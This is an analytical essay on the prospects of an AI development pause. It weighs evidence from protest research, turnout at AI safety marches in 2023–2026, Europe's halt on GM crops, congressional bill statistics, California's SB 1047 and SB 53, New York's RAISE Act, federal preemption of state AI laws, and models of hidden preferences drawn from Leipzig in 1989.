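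The experiment measured what politicians intended just after watching a news item about a protest, before any lobbyist or party whip had spoken to them. Legislators never see coverage of most small protests, but the experiment guaranteed that they did, so an ordinary protest probably has less effect.

### Separating cause from coincidence

Big protests tend to happen where opinion is already moving, so a law that follows one might have passed without it. Researchers have used rainfall to get around this problem, because rain keeps people at home whatever the prevailing opinion in their district.

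*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) uses rainfall to estimate the effects of the rallies of 15 April 2009, which made the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, nationally prominent. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended, in several hundred places. The paper compares counties where it rained that day with counties that had been just as likely to get rain but stayed dry. The dry counties had bigger rallies, and later had stronger local Tea Party groups, more conservative public opinion and more Republican votes in the 2010 congressional elections. Their representatives also voted more conservatively in Congress. Each extra protester added roughly 7 to 14 Republican votes, so the rallies must have influenced many people who stayed at home.

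One weakness of the method is that rain affects many things besides protest. *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (Mellon, 2024) lists 194 variables that other researchers had linked to the weather, though most seem unlikely to matter for a single wet afternoon in April. A more serious weakness is that rain falls on whole regions at once, so hundreds of counties amount to far fewer independent comparisons. Madestam and colleagues reran their analysis with rain on other dates and did not get the same result, which makes a fluke less likely.

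The figure of 7 to 14 votes can't be applied to AI marches. The Tea Party had Fox News to publicise its rallies, national donors, and a major party eager to take up its demands. The rallies also influenced elections and voting records in general, which is less than getting a particular law passed.

Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 points in counties near nonviolent protests. To estimate the effect of violent protest, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the assassination of Martin Luther King. The riots moved white voters towards the Republicans by between 1.5 and 7.9 points, probably enough to give Richard Nixon that year's presidential election.

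That range is very wide, and the claim about Nixon depends on simulating an election without the riots. The result for nonviolent protest comes from comparing similar counties rather than from rainfall, and those counties may have differed in ways the data missed. Violence also doesn't always push voters to the right. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019), in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?*, found that voters living near the 1992 Los Angeles riot became more willing to fund public schools.

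Most AI campaigners have rejected violence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from an activist, and that PauseAI and Stop AI responded by condemning violence. PauseAI also forbids its members to break any law.

In *Amplifying Public Opinion*, Agnone (2007) studied American federal environmental laws from 1960 to 1998 and found that favourable public opinion had more effect on lawmaking when there was also more protest. This is only a correlation over a few decades, but it fits the other findings. AI safety campaigners already have public opinion on their side, so protest could do more for them than for a movement that still has to win a majority.

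### The 3.5% figure

Campaigners often say that a movement wins once 3.5% of the population takes part. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. For the book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. All of them aimed to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or break away from a state. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth later noticed that none of these campaigns had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak, and publicised the figure in a 2013 talk.

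The 3.5% rule has at least two exceptions. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2020) names Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011, where more than 3.5% of the population took part and the ruler stayed in power with the help of foreign troops. Chenoweth treats the figure as a rule of thumb and points out that many campaigns won with far fewer people. Few campaigns have reached 3.5%, so the original claim that none of them had failed was based on a small number of cases.

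In Britain 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people, and in the United States it is about 12 million. The largest AI march drew about 1,000 people, 1/2,400 of the British figure. This gap doesn't rule out a regulatory law, because a law doesn't pass in the way that a dictatorship falls. A dictator loses power when soldiers, officials and workers stop obeying, and soldiers are less willing to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives. A legislature can pass a law without anyone defecting, as long as enough members vote for it, and they may have reasons for voting yes that have nothing to do with crowds.

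Most laws pass without large protests. Burstein and Sausner (2005), in *The Incidence and Impact of Policy-Oriented Collective Action*, took a random sample of policy proposals in Congress and found little collective action of any kind on most of them. Large protests don't guarantee a law either. About a million people rallied for nuclear disarmament in New York in 1982 but did not get the weapons freeze they wanted.

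If both successful and failed proposals usually lack a big march, then lacking one has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change the estimate. The ratio is probably somewhat lower for a pause. A pause would threaten some of the richest companies in the world, unlike the typical bill in Burstein and Sausner's sample, so it may need more public pressure than usual to pass.

### AI protests since 2023

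AI safety protests started very small. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, recalls in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that only he and one other campaigner attended the group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. That October, PauseAI announced its largest protest yet, in seven places across six countries, and 30 to 40 people came to the one in San Francisco.

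Crowds were larger in 2026. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports that more than 300 people marched in London in February, from OpenAI's offices to those of Google and Meta. A newer group, Stop the AI Race, marched in San Francisco in the spring. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, written by one of its speakers, implies a turnout of roughly 150. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reports that hundreds marched between the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July.

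The crowds in San Francisco then shrank. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports about two dozen people at a technology conference in September, and about as many joined October's walkout.

Estimates of turnout at the November march in London conflict. CiudadCCS reports about 1,000 people, while Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reports hundreds. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) also gives around 1,000 and adds that PauseAI called the march its largest rally to date. Two weeks later, hundreds marched through London again, according to Mills and *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Royle, 2026).

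| Date | Place | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, Google DeepMind | 2 | Organiser, in Foot |
| 21 October 2023 | San Francisco | 30–40 | A participant |
| From 2023 | San Francisco, PauseAI's events | 25–40 each | Organiser |
| February 2026 | London, OpenAI to Google and Meta | More than 300 | CiudadCCS, counter not named |
| Spring 2026 | San Francisco | Roughly 150 | A speaker, in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* |
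| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco, three AI companies | Hundreds | Local reporter, Hunter |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, Dreamforce conference | About two dozen | Local television, Torrez |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco, OpenAI (one of 50 cities and campuses) | About two dozen | Local radio, KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | London, BBC to Downing Street | About 1,000, or "hundreds" | CiudadCCS, counter not named; Anadolu Ajansı |
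| 5 December 2026 | London, BBC to Downing Street | Hundreds | Partisan newspaper, Royle; also Mills |

Most of these figures are loose estimates, and several come from people with an interest in a high number. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, so London's turnout might have tripled between February and November or grown much less.

The day of the week explains part of the pattern. The spring and July marches in San Francisco and the two recent ones in London were all on Saturdays, while the Dreamforce protest was on a Thursday morning and the October walkout on a Tuesday. Low public attention can't explain the poor turnout at Dreamforce. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) reports the protest alongside news that Anthropic's chief executive had endorsed slowing the AI race and that OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing. The same week, campaigners gathered outside Downing Street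 after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% (IBTimes UK, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026). The size of the Dreamforce crowd was therefore a very misleading measure of public feeling.

In Lohmann's model, it matters who attends a protest. About four-fifths of the San Francisco crowd in October 2023 already belonged to the local community of people worried about AI risk, by one participant's estimate. The spring march was bigger but drew on much the same community. According to *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, most marchers thought AI was quite likely to kill everyone, and virtually all of them came because they knew someone else who was going. A politician would be right to discount nearly all of these people as committed activists.

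The London march of 5 December included people whom a politician would find harder to discount. Royle reports that 35 of them came by coach from north Devon, where a company wants to build a large data centre near the town of Great Torrington. One was a farmer and local councillor worried about water after a severe drought. Spending a day on a coach takes real effort, and a farmer is not the usual AI protester. But these marchers were objecting to a data centre, and a government could satisfy them by refusing planning permission while AI development carried on as before. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for "greater democratic oversight and regulation" rather than a pause.

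Adding the November and December crowds together would thus overstate support for a pause. Campaigners could try to bring the two groups together, but the larger crowd would be less united, which Wouters and Walgrave's results suggest is a disadvantage. People in the movement disagree about whether the larger crowd would be worth the loss of unity. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement holds together because its many factions share one overall goal, and wondered whether AI groups could ever agree on one. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expected passionate newcomers with a poor understanding of the problem to overwhelm any alliance.

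### Whether a flat movement stays flat

In an online discussion among people worried about AI, a PauseAI organiser said that attendance at the San Francisco protests had stayed at about 25 to 40. Another participant replied that a protest movement that has not grown substantially for many months is unlikely to start growing, and that founding it early achieves little. In their experience, large protests come after heavy media coverage and don't need a long series of small ones first, as with the protests against an American internet copyright bill and a new railway station in Germany. Others answered that both had drawn on decades of earlier activism, and that a small group provides the organisation needed when a trigger event occurs.

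San Francisco is the better test of this argument, because turnout there was flat. It then rose to roughly 150 and to hundreds within a few months of 2026, so years of stagnation did not prevent growth. But the growth didn't obviously come from the group that had stagnated. Stop the AI Race organised the spring march, and most of the people who came had stayed away from PauseAI's events. The speaker who described it attributed this to timing and branding. PauseAI's banners were on display in July, so the groups overlapped. Still, a critic could fairly say that it took a new organisation to achieve the growth PauseAI had failed to achieve for years.

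The London rally followed a trigger event. Miller told Foot that PauseAI UK had grown steadily for three years before "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". Tens of thousands of people signed up within days, after stories about AI agents hacking companies and the extinction warning. About two months later the group held its largest rally. This is roughly what the defenders of small groups predicted, since alarmed people had a group to join and organisers to plan a march. It also fits the view that media coverage comes first. Few of the new supporters attended, though. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the November crowd was at most a twentieth of their number.

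Separating the two explanations requires places that had the same news but no group. The nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011 roughly allows that comparison. The day after the tsunami, about 60,000 people in south-west Germany formed a human chain that organisers had planned before the accident. Two weeks later more than 200,000 marched in four German cities, and that summer the German parliament voted to close every nuclear plant by 2022. French viewers saw the same pictures on television, but France, which has far more reactors, kept its plants. The comparison favours organisation, but not necessarily small groups, because German anti-nuclear campaigners had already brought out over 100,000 people in 2010.

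The Tea Party study is better evidence because it shows that turnout on one early day affected the strength of local groups much later. This suggests that early protests can have lasting effects, but also that a rally of two dozen people has smaller ones than a rally of two thousand.

The claim that flat movements stay flat has therefore held up poorly, and a forecaster who used it to dismiss AI protest in 2025 would have been wrong within a year. There is still reason to doubt how much the early years of small protests contributed. For judging a pause, the main change since then is that at least one group can now get about 1,000 people to a street protest. That slightly improves the chance that a pause would pass after a trigger event, but it does not make such an event more likely.

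### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

European campaigners stopped a profitable technology, genetically modified (GM) crops, in the late 1990s without large crowds. GM crops had attracted little public interest in Europe during the 1980s. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and the first GM crops arrived from America the same year. In February 1997 scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. These events made people uneasy about what scientists and companies were doing to farming, though they didn't show that GM food was dangerous.

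Activists took advantage of the mood against GM crops by staging stunts. Some dressed as superheroes and occupied offices of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company. Others protested naked at the World Food Summit or tore up test fields. There seem to have been no demonstrations of tens of thousands of people against GM crops in those years. But between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other big chains had followed by spring 1999.

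The policy changed just as quickly. In January 1997 the European Commission approved a GM maize over the objections of most member states, and Austria and Luxembourg soon banned it. The European Union approved its last GM crop of the decade in 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until stricter rules were in place. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes in the council of member governments, enough to block an approval, which needed 62. The Commission could still have forced approvals through, as it had with the maize, but it stopped trying. The halt lasted until 2004, and its effects lasted much longer. In 2018 farmers in the European Union grew GM crops on about 0.1 million hectares, compared with over 70 million in the United States.

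Someone judging the European campaign against GM crops by the size of its protests in 1996 would have dismissed it. But it is a single case, and it comes up in discussions of AI because it succeeded. American activists also held small protests against GM crops and didn't win a halt. Since turnout was low in both places, it can't explain why the outcomes differed.

The European campaign against GM crops owed more to political allies and the approval procedure than to protest turnout. Green parties joined the governments of Italy, France and Germany between 1996 and 1998, so campaigners had sympathetic ministers. They also had the easier task of preventing something. No GM crop could go on sale in Europe without official approval, and a few governments could halt approvals by refusing to cooperate. American AI companies need no such approval to train a new model, so a pause requires Congress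 to pass a law. Its supporters would have to win nearly all the votes that the European campaigners could lose and still succeed. Shoppers also gave up very little when GM ingredients disappeared, whereas many people and businesses now depend on AI. A pause on new systems would, however, let them keep the ones they have.

Under a licensing law, sympathetic officials could bring about something close to a pause by withholding approval for new AI systems, and a small but well-placed movement might be enough to persuade them. Britain has no such law yet, but its campaigners have at least been heard. On the day of PauseAI UK's September protest, according to Foot, the prime minister's deputy, Louise Haigh, told a trade union conference that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people developing AI. She promised to work with other countries on safety but did not mention a pause.

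## Reading sponsors, committee action and votes

Polls and marches can influence a law, but only legislators can pass one, so their support is usually the best guide of the three once a bill has come to a vote. Most bills never get that far. Early on there is little to count except sponsors, and a long list of them raises a bill's chances less than one would expect.

### How many bills become law

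Volden and Wiseman (2011), in *Breaking Gridlock*, followed every public bill that members of the House of Representatives introduced from 1973 to 2002.

| Stage reached | Number of bills | Share of these that became law |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced in the House | 119,040 | 4.1% |
| Reached the House floor | 11,224 | 44% |
| Passed the House | 9,207 | 53% |

More than nine in ten bills died in committee. Reaching the floor is therefore strong evidence for a bill's passage. Every bill that became law reached the floor, compared with about 5.5% of those that failed, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 18. The ratio for majority support in the polls was 1.28.

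*Determinants of legislative success in House committees* (Thomas and Grofman, 1992) gives similar figures for both chambers in 1981–82. Committees approved 10% of bills, and 37% of those became law. A hearing is a weaker sign than a committee vote, because a chair may hold one just to publicise a problem. A bill's chance of becoming law after a hearing is presumably between 4% and 40%, a range too wide to be much help.

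House passage is a weaker sign that a bill will become law than it used to be. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, found that 28% of House-passed bills became law on their own between 2017 and 2023, and another 7% to 12% became law as part of other legislation. The share of all introduced bills that become law has also fallen. Oregon Catalyst's *How effective are Oregon's members of Congress?* counts 16,213 bills and 274 laws in the 2023–25 Congress, a rate of about 1.7%.

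How often bills become law also depends on their subject. In the 1973–2002 data, about 10% of bills on public lands became law, compared with 4.4% on science and technology and 1.3% on social welfare. Major bills seem to do much better, since 32% of those that the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac* wrote up became law. But the Almanac's editors chose them at the end of the year, when most had already reached the floor, so 32% is a poor estimate for a newly introduced bill. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. At the usual rates, one or two in every fifty would become law.

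### What a sponsor's signature is worth

A lead sponsor introduces a bill, and cosponsors add their names to it. Cosponsors don't have to speak for the bill, lobby colleagues or even vote for it, and they can withdraw their names until a committee reports it. Some also sign much more readily than others. In 1977–78, one representative cosponsored 563 bills and another only 14, so a signature from the second was much more informative.

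Still, legislators rarely vote against a bill they have cosponsored, according to research cited in *Are Bipartisan Lawmakers More Effective?* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2021). Kessler and Krehbiel (1996), in *Dynamics of Cosponsorship*, found that the timing of House members' signatures in 1993–94 fitted an attempt to inform colleagues better than an attempt to please constituents. It is less clear that colleagues act on the information. Wilson and Young (1997), in *Cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress*, found that cosponsors helped bills in committee but did not predict final passage.

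Who sponsors or cosponsors a bill seems to matter more than how many members do. Thomas and Grofman sampled every tenth House bill from 1981 to 1984 and estimated which factors made committee approval more likely. The chance of approval rose by 11 to 14 percentage points if the sponsor chaired the committee. It rose by 12 to 14 points if at least two committee members from each party had cosponsored the bill, though that estimate is uncertain. One more Democratic cosponsor on the committee added 0.7 points, at a time when Democrats controlled the House. But when Thomas and Grofman replaced these details with the total number of cosponsors, it predicted success about as well, so their data can't show which matters more.

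Harbridge-Yong and colleagues had far more data, covering members of both chambers from 1973 to 2016. After they allowed for seniority, party and similar advantages, a member's legislative success had no clear relation to their average number of cosponsors, but it was related to the share who came from the other party. House members whose share was about 19 points higher got 13% more laws passed. The benefit peaked when cosponsors were split about evenly between the parties. This is a correlation across members' careers, not a test of individual bills, but if it carried over to a bill with a 4.1% chance, the chance would rise to about 4.6%. Chairing a committee had a far larger effect, adding 1.75 laws per Congress, compared with the average House member's total of 0.71.

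In *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, Nay (2016) forecast whether 68,863 bills from 2001 to 2015 would become law, using a model trained only on earlier Congresses. With the information available when a bill was introduced, the model gave a randomly chosen bill that became law a higher chance than a randomly chosen bill that did not in about 85% of comparisons. Having a sponsor in the majority party was among the best signs that a bill would become law, and having more cosponsors was also a good sign.

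The figure rose to 96% with the latest text and sponsor list, but part of that improvement is circular. Bills change and gain cosponsors as they advance, so a long list can be a result of success. The archived list is often much longer than the list on the date being tested, so a back-test must use the list from that date.

Someone assessing a new bill should first check whether a sponsor chairs the relevant committee or at least belongs to the majority, then whether the bill has sponsors from both parties, and only then how many sponsors it has. The Sanders–Casar bill fails the first check because both lead sponsors sit with the minority.

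### Where the counts go wrong

Members of Congress may reintroduce a bill that fails. They first introduced what became the Family and Medical Leave Act in 1985. It failed in four successive Congresses, twice because President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, and President Clinton signed it within weeks of taking office in 1993. Statistics on individual bills would show mostly failures, though the proposal became law. If a bill had a 4% chance in each Congress and the attempts were independent, it would have nearly an 8% chance over two. Because the same opponents are often still there, the attempts usually aren't independent, and the true chance is somewhere between 4% and 8%.

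A bill's text can also become law inside another bill. Representative Don Bacon introduced 59 bills in 2023–25 and none became law on its own. Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, traced 11 of them into other laws, several through the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, found that more Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own. An AI bill with two sponsors and no hearing could therefore still become law if someone attached it to the defence bill.

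When Congress replaces a bill's text, support for the original bill is no evidence of support for the new text. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform, began as a short bill on housing tax for service members, which the House passed 416 to 0. The Senate replaced the text, and the House passed the new version 219 to 212.

Cosponsor counts can also overstate a bill's chances. Party leaders decide what reaches the House floor, and Republican speakers have often followed the "Hastert Rule" of blocking any bill that most of their own party opposes, even if the whole House would pass it. In 2021–22, a bill to restore Social Security benefits to some retired teachers and police officers had more than 300 House cosponsors, well above the 218 votes needed to pass it, but never got a floor vote. In the next Congress, its supporters collected 218 signatures on a discharge petition,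 which forces a vote over the leaders' objections, and the bill became law in January 2025. Signing such a petition defies the leadership, so it is stronger evidence of support than cosponsoring. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in July 2024, but no discharge petition forced a House vote, and House leaders let the bill lapse.

### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have forbidden developers to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Only three other senators were coauthors. But California enacted around 40% of its bills in 2023–24, a far higher share than Congress, and Democrats held both chambers. An observer who applied the congressional base rate, or dismissed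 the bill because it had few coauthors, would have been much too pessimistic about its chances in the legislature.

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. On 28 August the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16, and the Senate then approved the changes 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom was signing about five in six of the bills that reached him, so the same observer would by then have put the bill's chance of becoming law above 80%, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

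Some signs had pointed to a veto. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. In mid-September Newsom said publicly that he worried it would discourage AI development in the state. The Assembly vote was also too small to override a veto. An override takes 54 votes there, six more than the bill had received, and California's legislators had not overridden a governor for more than 40 years. The decision was therefore Newsom's alone, and the legislature's votes could not be used to predict it.

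Newsom's veto was also a misleading sign of whether California would regulate the most advanced AI while he was governor. He accepted in his veto message that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he asked a group of experts to advise on a different approach. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

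In October 2024, the odds of California passing an AI safety law by the end of 2025 depended on what the law would require. Despite the veto, there was a fairly good chance that the state would make AI developers publish safety plans. It was less likely to forbid the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and it had not done so by the deadline.

### New York's RAISE Act, and what both states gave up

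New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, although most bills introduced there fail. Reinvent Albany's *One in Nine Bills Introduced by NYS Legislature Becomes Law* (2025) found that the governor signed 11% of bills introduced in 2023–24, and that about half could not pass because they were introduced in only one chamber. This implies a rate of roughly 22% for bills with sponsors in both chambers, as the RAISE Act had. It passed the Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22 in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law.

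| | Release of an unreasonably dangerous model | Largest penalty | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Forbidden | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | 72 hours |
| SB 53 (signed) | Not forbidden | $1 million per violation | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Forbidden | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | 72 hours |
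| RAISE Act, as rewritten | Not forbidden | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 72 hours |

In both states the governor accepted the duty to disclose but rejected the power to stop a release. Counting bills would hide this, because the count would be one failure and two successes. Large majorities of legislators had voted for the stronger versions, so their votes were good evidence that some AI safety law was viable, but not that those versions were.

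Advocates of a pause therefore can't cite SB 53 or the RAISE Act as proof that stricter laws are viable. If anything, the two laws are slight evidence against a pause's viability, since a pause would interfere with developers far more than the clause both governors refused. The two cases are not fully independent, though, because New York copied much of California's text. A weak law may make a stronger one easier to pass later by giving officials staff and information they lacked, but it may also let legislators feel that they have dealt with the problem.

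### The federal bar on state AI laws

The proposal that could have blocked both laws had much stronger backing than either. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The White House, several of the largest technology companies and Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the relevant Senate committee, supported the bar. The bill was almost certain to pass in some form, and it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, rather than 60 votes, because it was moving under the budget procedure. After the House passed the bill 215 to 214, a forecaster would have given the bar good odds of becoming law.

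But the House had voted on the whole package. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she had not known about the AI clause and would have voted no because of it. Her vote would have been enough to defeat the bill. By the end of June, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a five-year version with Cruz, abandoned it about a day later, and proposed removing the clause. The Senate removed it early on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

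The 99–1 vote was good evidence that a blanket bar could not pass that week, but weak evidence about whether senators would accept one in another form. Cruz himself was one of the 99. Democrats held 47 seats and needed only four Republicans to win. Once they evidently had those four, the bar's remaining supporters gained nothing by voting for a measure that would fail and that their own governors disliked. Senators with much the same private opinions could have produced a vote of 51 to 49.

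Supporters of preempting state AI laws did not give up. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that by November Republicans were circulating new language that they hoped to attach to the defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement followed, but no statute had been passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

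The proposal kept getting narrower in Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the version that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would override state laws on developing AI models, but not on using them, and would expire after three years. Three members of each party put their names to it, the balance that Harbridge-Yong and colleagues found most effective, but safety groups still attacked it. The two then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed going further and letting any state law survive if it protects people more than the federal one does, which could turn a proposal that began as a ban on state rules into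 a national minimum.

This affects whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act are viable, because a viable policy has to last. Trahan's office said that the June draft would "federalize" the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois. Federal law would then replace the state laws but apply many of their duties nationwide. Roll Call reports that the draft requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, much as SB 53 does. SB 53 has thus gained supporters in Congress that the stronger SB 1047 never had.

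Colorado's legislature passed a law in 2024 on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, and the governor signed it, but it never took effect. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a milder law based on notices. Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department had both sued over the original law, and the state backed down before any court had ruled.

If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before 3 January, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. Trahan, but not Obernolte, will belong to that majority. Nay found that having a sponsor in the majority party is one of the biggest advantages a new bill can have, so a law that leaves stronger state rules in place now has better prospects in the House than one that overrides them.

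## Looking for support that people hide

Polls, crowds and sponsor lists show only the support that people are willing to express. Campaigners for a pause can argue that its real support is larger because voters, legislators and employees of AI companies keep their views to themselves. People do sometimes hide their views, and when Eastern Europeans stopped hiding theirs in 1989, governments that had looked secure fell within months. But hidden support is also convenient to claim, because it can be used to explain away any low figure.

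### How silence starts and ends

Social pressure sometimes leads people to state a preference in public that differs from the one they hold in private. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and used it in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the revolutionaries.

In Kuran's model each person has a private preference, x, which is the position they would take in a secret ballot. It runs from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition). Their public preference is the side they take openly. Two things affect that choice. Each side rewards its open supporters with company, protection and status, and a bigger side has more to give. People also dislike saying what they don't believe, and the further a statement is from their real view, the more they dislike it. If S is the share of the public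 that someone expects to back the opposition, that person will openly join it when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here F is the reward for siding with the opposition, f is the reward for siding with the government, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. When S is close to 0, the opposition can offer very little, so even people who detest the government may praise it. If one of them speaks out, S rises slightly. That makes it a little easier for the next most hostile person to speak out, and if they do, it becomes easier for someone less hostile.

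The process can stop early or never start. Kuran works through several invented societies, most of which begin with everybody publicly backing the government. In one, the opposition would win over the whole population if people came to expect that more than 20% supported it. In another, the tipping point is 50%, and the opposition stops growing at 80%. In a different society, no revelation could start the process, because too few people dislike the government strongly enough. In another, speaking out suddenly becomes easier and a few opponents come forward, but the movement stalls at 5%. Growing discontent isn't enough either. In one example, a fifth of the population privately sides entirely with the opposition, but nobody says so in public.

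In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on a single person. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts protesting alone. The person with threshold 1 sees this and joins, then the person with threshold 2 joins them, and so on until all 100 are protesting.

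If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first protester would start as before, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two others, so nobody would join. The average threshold would rise from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference no poll could detect. So of two publics that look the same beforehand, one can end with 100 protesters and the other with one. An observer who saw the lone protester would be wrong to conclude that the other 99 didn't care, and also wrong to expect them to join soon.

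Real publics are probably less finely balanced than the one in Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behavior makes the model's outcome easier to predict. If people who normally join after seeing two protesters occasionally join after seeing one, a single missing person no longer stops the protest from growing.

Both models also assume that a bigger crowd attracts more people, which isn't always true. Researchers at the University of Cologne gave German activists different predictions of how many people would attend their side's demonstration. Left-wing activists were 5.8 percentage points more likely to take part if they expected a large crowd, but right-wing activists were 6.1 points less likely. Some people apparently turn out because they think the cause has too few supporters.

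### Leipzig in the autumn of 1989

In East Germany's local elections of May 1989, the authorities announced that nearly 99% of voters had approved their candidates, though activists who watched the counting found signs of fraud. People who openly opposed the government risked prison. In Leipzig, people met on Mondays for peace prayers at St Nicholas' Church, and on 4 September some of them stayed to demonstrate outside.

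The city's Museum in der Runden Ecke gives turnout for the following weeks in three pieces titled *September 25, 1989*, *October 2, 1989* and *October 9, 1989*. The last figure in the table is from *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)* by German History in Documents and Images.

| Monday | Turnout |
|---|---|
| 25 September | About 5,000 |
| 2 October | Up to 20,000 |
| 9 October | At least 70,000 |
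| 16 October | 120,000 |
| 23 October | About 250,000 |

Turnout thus grew fiftyfold in four weeks, in a city of roughly half a million. The weekly increases are less certain. In *LEGIDA gezählt*, Pravemann and Poppe (2015) call the figure of 70,000 for 9 October an arbitrary estimate and report that the true number must have been between 124,500 and 166,000. If they and the usual figure for 16 October are both right, the crowd did not grow between those two Mondays, and the largest increase came on 9 October, the most frightening day.

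On 9 October the government had 8,000 security personnel waiting in Leipzig, four months after Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing. The crowd was so large that the commanders withdrew their forces. From then on East Germans knew they could march and go home safely. Erich Honecker, the country's leader, resigned on 18 October, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, followed 42 of these Monday demonstrations up to 1991. Kuran's explanation relies more on speaking out becoming less risky, while Lohmann emphasises that each crowd gave other citizens information about how bad the regime was. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) summarises the model as one in which the regime collapses once people learn that more than a critical number of them support an alternative. In this account, the demonstrations later faded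 because people had less to learn from them. The turnout figures fit both explanations. Events elsewhere also helped, as the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made a crackdown less likely and tens of thousands of East Germans were leaving through Hungary and other neighbouring countries.

Kuran warns against concluding in hindsight that the East German government was bound to fall. After a revolution people talk freely about their old grievances, and historians can use those grievances to build almost any explanation they like. Even the best-informed people have failed to foresee revolutions. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, 16 months before he fled. As late as the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who would replace him, privately doubted that the Shah could be overthrown. Lenin told an audience in early 1917 that older men like himself would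 not live to see Russia's revolution, which came within weeks.

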